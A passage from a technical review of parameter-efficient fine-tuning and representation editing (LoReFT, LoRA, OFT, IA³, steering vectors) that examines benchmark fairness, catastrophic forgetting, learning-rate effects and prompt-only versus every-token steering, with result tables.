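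Fixed token positions were not much better than random ones. When Huang and colleagues picked the tokens at random, 11 attempts scored between 24.5 and 28.1. All were far above the untrained model, and the best was less than a point below LoReFT. The choice of layers mattered more. With one of the selection rules, editing only the first half of the layers scored 30.5, compared with 24.6 for the second half. An early edit can influence other tokens through more of the remaining layers.

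### When training makes a good model worse

Newer models can solve most school arithmetic problems before any fine-tuning, so training can improve their performance less and damage it more. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained five such models on 5,000 examples each. The table gives average scores on three sets of word problems, GSM8K, SVAMP and MathQA, after training on Math10K. BREP is their proposed method.

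| Model | Before training | LoRA | LoReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 84.8 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 91.4 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 93.5 |

LoReFT lowered the average on every model, by 3.6 to 8.1 points, while LoRA stayed within a point of the starting score. Freezing the weights therefore did not protect an ability the models already had, even though the training was meant to improve it. Poor training data can't fully explain the drop, since LoRA used the same data. Unsuitable settings might, because LoReFT's inventors warn that the method can be sensitive to them.

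On harder problems, LoRA sometimes lowered scores too. After Llama-3.1 8B was trained on a different set of worked solutions, its MATH500 score fell from 59.8 to 42.6 with LoReFT and to 43.7 with LoRA.

Liang and colleagues looked for the cause mainly by studying RED, an older method that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. In one test, a model trained with RED wrote the opening of a solution and the original model finished it. The longer the opening, the less often the final answer was right.

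In another test, they found a direction in the hidden state along which the model encodes the size of a number. Pushing the hidden state by 0.04 along this direction was enough to cause more than five errors per 1,000 four-digit additions, and over 1,000 of RED's edits pushed it further than that. Of 114 wrong answers they examined, 52 involved confused numbers or miscalculations. They didn't classify the original model's errors this way, so the edits may not have caused all 52.

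*ReFT* suggests that the edit's influence may fade as the answer grows, whereas Liang and colleagues argue that the edit's errors accumulate. Both explanations could be right, each for a different method, because LoReFT edits only the prompt, while RED edits every token, including those the model generates. It is unclear whether disturbed number encoding also explains LoReFT's losses.

BREP makes the same type of edit as RED but restricts it. It trains on only the first 64 tokens of each solution, edits only the first eight tokens that the model generates, and keeps the length of the added bias near a target. On Llama-3 8B, BREP scored 42.7 on MATH500. Removing the control on bias length lowered the score to 39.4, and removing the restriction to early tokens lowered it to 37.6. Smaller and fewer edits therefore gave better results on the target task. But BREP's averages on the easier problems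 are only 0.1 to 2.4 points above the original models', so its advantage over RED and LoReFT comes mostly from not making the models worse. The researchers also tested their maths-trained models on other subjects, but left LoReFT out of that comparison.

### LoRA followed by LoReFT

If LoRA is better at long reasoning and LoReFT trains fewer parameters, it is natural to try combining them. *HEFT* (Hill, 2025) trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B with LoRA, merged the result into the weights, froze them, and then trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit at one layer. The task was BoolQ, where the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question.

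Combining LoRA and LoReFT, with three training passes each, gave 85.17% accuracy. Twenty passes with LoRA alone gave 85.05%, and twenty with LoReFT alone gave 83.36%. The combination's lead over LoRA amounts to about four of the 3,270 test questions, which is well within chance, though Hill calls the result a "profound synergistic effect". The combination trained in about a fifth of the time, but Hill compared it only with 20-pass runs, so LoRA alone might have done as well after three passes. Because the answers were one word long, the test also didn't measure whether the combination helps with long reasoning.

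### How fair were the comparisons?

"ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" compares newly trained LoReFT and DiReFT models with baseline scores copied from earlier papers. This saves a lot of computation, but the result depends on which paper the scores come from.

In *ReFT*'s classification results, whether LoReFT beats LoRA depends on which paper the LoRA scores come from. The main comparison takes LoRA's scores on RoBERTa-base from the paper that introduced RED. An appendix takes them from the paper that introduced VeRA and covers six of the eight datasets. On those six, LoRA averages 83.4 in the first source and 86.6 in the second, with the same number of trained parameters. LoReFT scores just under 84 in both comparisons, about half a point above the first LoRA average and three points below the second. According to *ReFT*, VeRA's code picks the best training pass using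 the test data, which inflates scores. Even so, the three-point gap between the two LoRA averages is larger than several of the gaps between methods.

LoRA's score also depends on its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tried eight learning rates on GSM8K and on a programming test. At the lowest rate, a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA on GSM8K by 64.1 to 52.8. But when each method ran at its best rate, plain LoRA outscored most of the variants on both tests. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods and also found that poorly chosen learning rates had made many of the newer ones look better than they were. Neither study included LoReFT, but when a method beats a copied LoRA score, part of its lead may come from a poorly chosen learning rate for LoRA.

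LoRA's performance also depends on which weight matrices it updates. Schulman found that it works best on all of them, and that restricting it to the attention matrices hurts even if a higher rank makes up for the lost parameters. The LoRA baseline for instruction following seems to have been restricted in this way. It trained 0.1245% of Llama-2 7B, or about 8.39 million parameters. Rank-16 LoRA on two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers trains 8,388,608, and no single rank gives a matching number if feed-forward matrices are included. The baseline's win rate of 81.5 may therefore understate what LoRA can do. The LoRA baselines for commonsense and arithmetic trained more parameters, and their counts are consistent with updating both attention and feed-forward matrices.

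Some biases work against LoReFT. Its hyperparameters were never tuned on commonsense data, and test questions were kept out of the tuning. "ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" criticises many papers on parameter-efficient methods for tuning directly on test sets, which would raise the baselines' scores. Only rerunning both methods with equal tuning effort could show how much of LoReFT's 5.5-point commonsense lead is real.

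### Scores for the trained task only

Even with fair baselines, these experiments would measure only target gain. *ReFT* doesn't report the LLaMA models' scores before training, so readers can't calculate the gains. But all the methods start from the same model, so the difference between two methods' final scores equals the difference between their target gains.

The commonsense test questions come from the same eight datasets as the training questions. SVAMP is a slightly broader test because none of its problems are in Math10K, but they are still arithmetic word problems. Instruction following is the broadest test, but GPT-4 judged only which of two answers was better. The evaluation did not test whether the trained model could still do everything Llama-2 could do before training.

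In the first LoReFT benchmarks, LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned on commonsense reasoning in one experiment and on arithmetic in another. Giving each fine-tuned model the other's test, and comparing its score with the original model's, would have shown whether it had lost any of that ability.

The appendices don't fill this gap. They contain speed measurements, tests of how much an edit can memorise, and the demonstration that combines German with instruction following. In one memorisation test, a rank-1 edit stored up to 256 random pairings of a prompt with an output token.

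The five-example demonstration mentioned earlier made the chat model imitate GOODY-2, a joke chatbot that refuses almost every request on ethical grounds. One of the five training prompts was "What's 2+2?". The edit was meant to suppress ordinary helpfulness, so it would have been a good case for measuring how far the change spreads. The demonstration included sample answers but no benchmark.

Later authors have nevertheless credited ReFT with preserving other abilities. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering methods highly for specificity. They class ReFT as optimisation-based steering, which they give a plus, meaning that the literature commonly demonstrates the property.

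The survey rates ReFT above LoRA on specificity by comparing how the two methods are built, without a retention score for either. For ReFT's rating it cites only *ReFT*, reasoning that the method allows precise control because it edits selected layers and positions. That describes where the edit acts but doesn't show what happens to the rest of the model's abilities. LoRA gets a neutral rating because it adapts a model to whole tasks and doesn't offer fine-grained control. The survey does cite a measurement for steering vectors computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, a drop of 2–4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

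## What is lost after training on one task

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang et al.) measures how much full fine-tuning and ten parameter-efficient methods improve a model on the target task, and how well the model retains its general abilities. LoReFT isn't one of the ten, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. The most similar method tested is IA³, which also leaves the weights frozen and changes activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

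### Comparing losses at equal gain

For each method, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy of each model on 50,000 maths examples and another on 23,000 medical examples. The target score averages results on three sets of maths problems or eleven sets of medical questions. The general score averages results on three tests: IFEval, which measures whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit; Natural Questions, which contains factual questions; and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains reasoning puzzles.

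Before training, Qwen scored 35.3 in maths, 46.4 in medicine and 47.0 on the general tests. The table shows how many points each score rose or fell after supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers.

| Method | Trained parameters | Maths training: maths | Maths training: general | Medical training: medicine | Medical training: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
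| OFT, block 16 | 8.5 million | +7.0 | −4.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| OFT, block 32 | 17.6 million | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |
| OFT, block 64 | 35.7 million | +10.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 | −7.9 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 million | +7.0 | −5.3 | +0.8 | −10.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 million | +9.6 | −12.1 | +1.5 | −12.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 million | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
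| DoRA, rank 8 | 21.6 million | +7.0 | −6.7 | +1.7 | −10.9 |
| VeRA | 1.4 million | +4.1 | +0.3 | −17.9 | 0.0 |
| IA³ | 1.8 million | −0.2 | −2.3 | −16.3 | +1.3 |

OFT (orthogonal fine-tuning) multiplies each frozen weight matrix by a trained rotation. The rotation is made up of square blocks, and larger blocks have more parameters to train. Unlike this rotation, the orthonormal rows in LoReFT only define the subspace for an edit.

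Three of the settings ended with the same maths score, 42.33, a gain of 7.0 points, but their general scores fell by different amounts. The drop was 4.4 points with OFT, 5.3 with rank-4 LoRA and 6.7 with DoRA. Rank-8 LoRA gained slightly more in maths, 7.2 points, and its general score fell by 7.8 points.

Each number comes from a single training run, so it is much less certain that the method caused these differences. Going from block 32 to block 64 raised OFT's loss of general ability from 2.6 to 11.0 points, although the maths gain barely changed. LoRA lost less at rank 32 than at rank 16 while learning slightly more. Because neighbouring settings can differ this much, the one-point gap between OFT and rank-4 LoRA is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

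Full fine-tuning gained 15.3 points in maths and lost 12.7 on the general tests. No LoRA run gained more than 10.1 points in maths, so the table doesn't compare the two methods at equal gain. LoRA did clearly worse in medicine, where its general score fell almost as far as with full fine-tuning for less than half the gain. Training the Llama model on maths with LoRA even lowered its maths score, by two to four points, and its score on the general tests fell by 15 to 17. Full fine-tuning raised that model's maths score by six points and lowered its general score by 13.

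### The lightest methods

IA³ multiplies certain activations by a learned scaling factor for each channel. It can stretch or shrink existing values, whereas LoReFT can write new values along learned directions. The two methods train a similar number of parameters, which for LoReFT's usual configuration on a seven-billion-parameter model is about 2.1 million.

On Qwen, IA³ mostly failed to improve scores on the task it was trained on. Maths training did not change the maths score and lowered the general score by 2.3 points. Medical training raised the general score by 1.3 points but lowered the medical score by 16.3.

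IA³ did better than rank-8 LoRA on Llama. Maths training with IA³ raised the maths score by about two points and lowered the general score by 7.3, while LoRA lowered the two scores by 3.7 and 16.5. After medical training, the medical score fell by 2.3 points and the general score by 7.4 with IA³, compared with 3.1 and 25.0 with LoRA. This seems to support the idea that editing activations helps preserve a model's other abilities.

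VeRA trains about as few parameters as IA³, but it changes weights, while IA³ acts on activations. If acting on activations protected a model's general abilities, IA³ should retain more of them than VeRA, but it retained less in three of the four combinations of model and subject. The losses are more likely small because both methods change the model very little.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

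A lower general score doesn't always mean that the model has lost knowledge. Huang and colleagues also tested some of the trained models on six more benchmarks, including WinoGrande, where the model decides which of two nouns a sentence refers to. A model that had only lost knowledge could still score about 50% by guessing. After maths training, the Llama model scored 12.7% with full fine-tuning and 12.2% with rank-8 LoRA, compared with 54.9% with IA³ and 57.5% with VeRA.

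A model that had only forgotten how to solve these sentences would still get about half of them right by guessing, so scores near 12% suggest that the models usually failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise. This may be partly because the maths training allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, while the main general tests had a limit of 1,024. A model that has learned to reason at length may reach that limit before it answers.

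In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and found a similar pattern with a broader set of tests, covering nine kinds of ability. Most of the loss was on tests where the model writes a full response, such as code, maths, instruction following and refusing harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense held up comparatively well. They suggest asking the same questions in both formats, to distinguish lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

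A model that no longer answers properly is worse for its users, even if it has lost no facts. A developer might repair an answering habit with a better prompt or a few examples, but these wouldn't bring back lost facts. The distinction matters especially for LoReFT, because its inventors suspect that it works largely by setting up the first few tokens of an answer. Multiple-choice tests alone could miss damage to how the model answers.

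The choice of tests can also change which method looks better. On the three main general tests, Qwen scored 41.7 after maths training with rank-4 LoRA and 34.2 after full fine-tuning. On the six further benchmarks, it scored 55.9 with LoRA and 57.8 with full fine-tuning.

### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

The expectation that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning usually rests on a study by Biderman and colleagues. They trained some models on about 100,000 instruction-response pairs and others on about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's performance outside the target subject. It also reduced forgetting more than weight decay and dropout, two common ways of restraining training. Full fine-tuning's weight changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update,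 which may explain why LoRA learned less.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reached a different conclusion by varying the learning rate. They pretrained small GPT-2 models themselves, so they could measure forgetting directly as the rise in loss on the original training text. They then fine-tuned the models on maths, general instructions or code at a range of learning rates, saved several checkpoints from each run, and plotted learning against forgetting. For every LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same was true of Llama-2 7B after maths training, in a setting close to that of Biderman and colleagues.

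The two results are compatible. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned most, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as in the older result. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. In their experiments, it then forgot less than LoRA for the same amount learned.

Full fine-tuning did better only when its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was the same one used in pretraining. It forgot more with a different optimiser.

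Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off in these experiments, which is evidence against the simple idea that an update in fewer directions does less harm. The hypothesis about LoReFT could still be true, because a low-rank change to a weight matrix and a low-rank edit to a hidden state restrict different things. But the claim that low rank helps a model retain its abilities needs direct evidence.

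To measure forgetting, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, sorted benchmark questions by whether the model could already answer them, trained it on those it got wrong, and counted how many of the others it then failed. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 1.5B could answer 168 questions it had previously got wrong on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but failed 188 it had previously got right. LoRA produced similar forgetting.

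They then tried to predict which questions a model would forget. For each question the model could already answer, they used gradients to compare the direction in weight space that would reduce the loss on that question with the direction that would reduce it on the new ones. If the two point in opposite directions, learning the new questions raises the loss on the old one. On MMLU, the small Qwen model forgot 49% of the third of questions where this conflict was strongest and 1.4% of the third where it was weakest.

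Yang and colleagues used this to design a training rule that updates a weight only if the change would help with both the old and the new questions. The rule left between a quarter and a half of all weights free to change, far more than LoRA trains. The small Qwen model again learned 168 MMLU questions, but forgot none of the old ones. The rule had an unrealistic advantage because it chose the weights using the same questions that were later used to measure forgetting. Still, the result shows that training can change hundreds of millions of weights without making a model forget the tested questions, so the number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of forgetting.

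LoRA sometimes causes much less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6% for LoRA and 19.9% for full fine-tuning. However, the model was BERT, trained on a series of tasks, and LoRA's final accuracy was five points lower.

### Smaller training steps

As Shuttleworth and colleagues found with LoRA, forgetting depends strongly on the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller rate can prevent much of the loss of general ability while the model does about as well on the target task. They also tested other remedies, including LoRA, averaging the old and new weights, and a method of their own that gives some tokens less weight in training. None eliminated the trade-off between general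 ability and performance on the target task.

When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a run with a smaller learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 point lower on the task than the run with the best task score, but 9.3 points higher on the general tests. They then tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size on each of three tasks. On chemistry questions, the combination with the highest sum of task and general scores gained 34.6 points on the task and lost 1.4 on the general tests. The combination with the best chemistry score gained only 2.2 points more on the task and lost 7.1 points more on the general tests.

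A developer who looks only at the target task would choose the second combination. Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods, including the first LoReFT benchmarks, used settings chosen this way.

Low learning rates don't always solve the problem. On questions from the American bar exam, the best combination gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points in general performance. When Joshi and colleagues limited the general loss to two points, the largest gain was 7.3. They didn't test low-rank methods.

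A standard approximation helps to explain why a smaller change can be such a good bargain. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that a pretrained model sits near a minimum of its pretraining loss L, where the slope is close to zero. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and Δ for a small change to them, then

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Halving Δ therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. The model isn't at a minimum for the new task, so the benefit there shrinks only by about half. If a full-sized update gained ten points and lost eight, the approximation would give a gain of five and a loss of two at half size.

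Huang and colleagues moved trained models part of the way back to the original by shrinking the weight change or, for OFT, reducing the angle of rotation. The block-32 OFT model scored 46.9 in maths and 44.4 on the general tests after training. With its rotation scaled down to 0.4, it scored 48.1 in maths and 47.5 on the general tests, slightly more than before any training. Stopping training earlier did not give the same benefit.

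A developer could do this to a LoReFT edit too, by multiplying the vector it adds by a number α between 0 and 1:

Φ_α(h) = h + αRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Plotting target and general scores for values in between would show whether LoReFT also changes the model more than the target task requires. This would take little compute because it requires no further training.

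The harm depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, since H makes some directions far more damaging than others. Joshi and colleagues used several measures of distance to track how far the weights moved during training, and found no noticeable difference between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting.

### OFT's advantage after tuning

PEFT-Arena used the same learning rate for all the parameter-efficient methods, four times that of full fine-tuning. Since forgetting depends so much on the learning rate, the ranking could change if each method had its own.

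In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA, OFT and four other methods and trained each model three times. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA caused the least forgetting in four of six maths settings and in both coding settings, while OFT had no consistent advantage.

Training Llama-3.1 8B on code, for example, raised its loss on Wikipedia text by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.025 with OFT. The model therefore gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average with LoRA, and about 2.5% less with OFT. OFT did slightly better than LoRA on one programming test and slightly worse on the other, so the two had learned similar amounts. Both increases in loss are small, but predicting Wikipedia text doesn't test whether a model still follows instructions. The experiment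 also doesn't include full fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that introduced parameter-efficient methods. Only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival, and only seven clearly documented choosing a learning rate for each on separate validation data. Few published rankings, for retention or anything else, are controlled well enough to show whether a difference of a point or two is real.

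### Learning from the model's own answers

In PEFT-Arena, Huang and colleagues found the largest difference in forgetting between supervised training and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

| Qwen2.5-7B, maths training | Supervised: maths | Supervised: general | GRPO: maths | GRPO: general |
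|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 | +12.3 | +1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | +11.6 | +1.3 |
| OFT, block 32 | +11.6 | −2.6 | +12.6 | +1.9 |

With GRPO, the three methods performed almost equally well on maths, and none reduced general ability. The kind of training mattered far more than the choice of parameters to train. In medicine, however, GRPO barely improved Qwen's performance, and the model's general score still fell by about four points with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

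The GRPO runs used learning rates 20 to 50 times smaller than the supervised runs did. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across such different kinds of training, but the smaller steps may account for part of the contrast.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. They ran dozens of versions each of supervised training and reinforcement learning, with different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between target and general scores. As the target score rose, general scores stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply in maths. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that learned a series of image and text tasks.

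Supervised training usually teaches a model to reproduce text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces, so it may need to change the model less. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) tested this idea by teaching models to solve jigsaw puzzles. When the researchers used correct answers from the reinforcement learning run for ordinary supervised training, the model learned the puzzles about as well as before and forgot much less. They conclude that the difference comes from the training data.

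Joshi and colleagues dispute that a model has to learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. They reran the worst case from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which had found that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised training. With different settings, supervised training of Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU matched GRPO's gain and barely lowered the model's scores on other tests. They also compared supervised training with a method in which the model learns from its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the right answer. After tuning, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. When trained for the bar exam, the self-guided model gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on other tests, while the supervised one gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Using the model's own answers still helps on some tasks, and it makes the results less sensitive to the learning rate.

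LoReFT normally learns from fixed answers, as in supervised training, so these findings apply to its training. Training a LoReFT edit on text unlike what the model would write could do harm that training the same edit function on other data would avoid.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that one factor explains these results, namely how far training moves the model's predictions on the new task, measured by the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. If they are right, a developer can predict forgetting without testing any old ability.

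They worked it out in a small network that looks at handwritten digits and has to say whether the digit is even or odd. For an even digit, any even answer counts as correct, so there are many ways to solve the task. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 0.4, gives each of the other four even digits 0.025, and divides the remaining 0.5 equally among the odd digits. Two trained networks might both answer with an even digit 99% of the time:

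- The first scales up all the even digits in proportion. Its KL divergence from the original is about 1.6.
- The second has learned to say "0" for every even digit. It gives "0" a probability of 0.95 and the other even digits 0.01 each, and its KL divergence is about 3.4.

Two solutions to a task can be equally accurate even though one changes the network's original predictions more. Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution with the smaller change because it rewards any correct answer. Supervised training fits the network to the labels it is given, which may require the larger change.

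Before this training, the network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They also trained a network by supervised learning on the correct labels that would give the smallest KL divergence, and it forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. Other measures, such as the size of the weight change or the number of weights changed, didn't predict forgetting consistently.

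In language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the measurements.

Later tests have been less favourable. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction on models that were learning new facts. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a second dataset of biomedical questions. Each of those correlations is based on only six trained models, which is too few to disprove the rule, but they suggest that it doesn't hold in general.

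*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence on an old task limits how much performance a model can lose on that task. A small divergence on the new task does not limit this loss unless the new data resemble the old.

The gap could be wide for LoReFT. A rank-1 edit made LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in response to a meaningless prompt. The edited model's predictions on that prompt differ enormously from the original's, so under the rule we would expect severe forgetting. But the edit might have a large effect on ordinary prompts or hardly any, and we can't determine which from the KL divergence on the training prompt.

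A researcher can avoid this problem by running the model on prompts unrelated to the training task, with the interventions on and off, and measuring how much its outputs differ. This requires no benchmark or second copy of the model, but it wouldn't show whether the answers get worse.

### A direct test of representation editing

*LoFiT* (2024) tested whether a method that edits representations preserves a model's other abilities. The method, also called LoFiT, selects a small share of a model's attention heads (the attention operations that run in parallel in each layer) and trains a fixed vector for each head to add to its output. The researchers used it to train Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and then tested the model on other benchmarks without giving it any examples. They report that LoFiT preserved the model's existing abilities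 better than the other parameter-efficient methods in every setting.

The LoFiT comparison is more direct evidence than IA³'s results, because LoFiT belongs to the same line of work as ReFT. But it lists the methods' TruthfulQA scores only for reference and doesn't match the methods by how much they improved on the target task. It therefore can't show whether LoFiT would still have kept more of the model's general abilities if every method had improved equally.

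A LoReFT edit can erase the difference between two hidden states. LoFiT's edit is gentler in this respect because it shifts every output by the same amount, as a steering vector does, so the differences between outputs remain.

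## Editing a few prompt tokens or every token

LoReFT edits only prompt tokens, whereas most steering methods add a vector to every token, including the ones the model generates. If repeated editing causes most of the damage to a model's other abilities, LoReFT's choice of tokens could matter more for preserving them than its low rank. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues trained some steering vectors to edit only prompt tokens and others to edit every token, then ran general benchmarks with the vectors applied.

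### Steering towards a concept

Each vector was meant to make a model bring a certain concept into its answers, whatever the question. One concept was "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". If asked which colours go with Christmas, a well-steered model might compare the red decorations to anthocyanins and the green ones to chlorophyll, as one of the training answers does.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, designed this task and a way to score it. For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

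3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, as when a fluent, relevant answer omits the concept.

For AxBench's instruction rating, the judge has to score only how closely the answer's topic matches the instruction, not how coherent or informative the answer is. A steered model could get a sum wrong and still receive full marks, so an AxBench score can't replace a test of general ability.

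### LoReFT and LoRA on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested two Gemma2 models, each with two sets of 500 concepts. The table gives overall scores for one set per model, and each method's average over all the sets they ran it on. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Average |
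|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |

LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model but did much worse than prompting on the larger one. LoReFT beat LoRA on all four concept sets. Both methods acted at four layers and learned from the same 72 examples per concept, but LoRA changed only one matrix in each layer, the one that produces the attention output. Schulman's finding that LoRA works best when applied to all of a model's matrices suggests that this baseline was weak. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts per set, and only on the smaller model.

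Changing the training objective raised the scores further. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained LoReFT, LoRA and steering vectors so that the model would favor an answer containing the concept over an ordinary answer to the same question. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this objective consistently worked better than ordinary language-model training for all three methods and narrowed the gap to prompting.

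In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to LoRA's published score by steering with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many features, few of which are active at once. Prompting still scored higher. They matched features to topics using labelled posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Because these topics were not the concepts on which LoRA was scored, the comparison with LoRA is only rough.

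### Training the direction and the strength together

A steering vector changes a hidden state h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Vectors trained with α fixed at 1 hardly work, even if researchers pick the best strength for each concept afterwards. Such vectors scored 0.024 on Gemma2-9B. Wu, Yu and colleagues did much better by drawing α at random from a set of values at each training step, but they still had to pick a strength for each concept after training, which takes hundreds of sample answers per vector.

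Bao and colleagues trained α along with v instead. One training step changes their product by

Δ(αv) = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales gradients so that each parameter changes by roughly its learning rate at each step. The edit becomes too large if both learning rates are too high and barely changes if both are too low. According to their analysis, all three terms keep a moderate size as the model's width n grows only if the product of the two learning rates stays constant. They therefore scaled the rate for α with √n and the rate for v with 1/√n, and started α at a multiple of √n. Trained this way, the every-token vector scored 0.821 on Gemma2-9B, compared with 0.788 for the version trained with random strengths.

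Joint training also makes the comparison of positions fairer, because nobody picks a low strength for one version by hand. The researchers did tune each version's training settings separately, choosing those with the best overall score on three concepts. Neither training objective penalised damage to other abilities.

The prompt-only version edits the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, at one layer. In Gemma's chat format these are all formatting tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text, so this version edits none of the user's own words. The every-token version edits the same layer at every position in the prompt and the answer. With language-model training, the prompt-only vectors scored slightly higher on AxBench than the every-token vectors, with 0.859 against 0.821 on Gemma2-9B and 1.049 against 0.919 on Qwen2.5-32B.

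### General benchmarks with the edit on

Bao and colleagues measured general ability by running condensed versions of MMLU and GSM8K with the vectors for 50 concepts, applied one at a time. Every prompt included five solved examples. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for vectors trained with the ordinary language-model loss. The last two rows use the same every-token vectors, with their strength reduced after training.

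| Steering method | Gemma2-9B: MMLU | Gemma2-9B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Prompt-only edit | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Every-token edit | 54.2 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 6.6 |
| Every-token edit, 80% strength | 67.2 | 32.4 | 51.5 | 32.7 |
| Every-token edit, 50% strength | 71.4 | 75.2 | 62.7 | 82.0 |

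The every-token edit almost wiped out the models' ability to solve the school maths problems in GSM8K, while the prompt-only edit lowered Gemma2-9B's score by about 25 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 19. The difference was less consistent on MMLU, where the two edits did equally badly on Gemma2-9B and only Qwen2.5-32B did much better with the prompt-only edit. Preference training made the every-token edit more harmful on most of these tests but hardly changed the results for the prompt-only edit.

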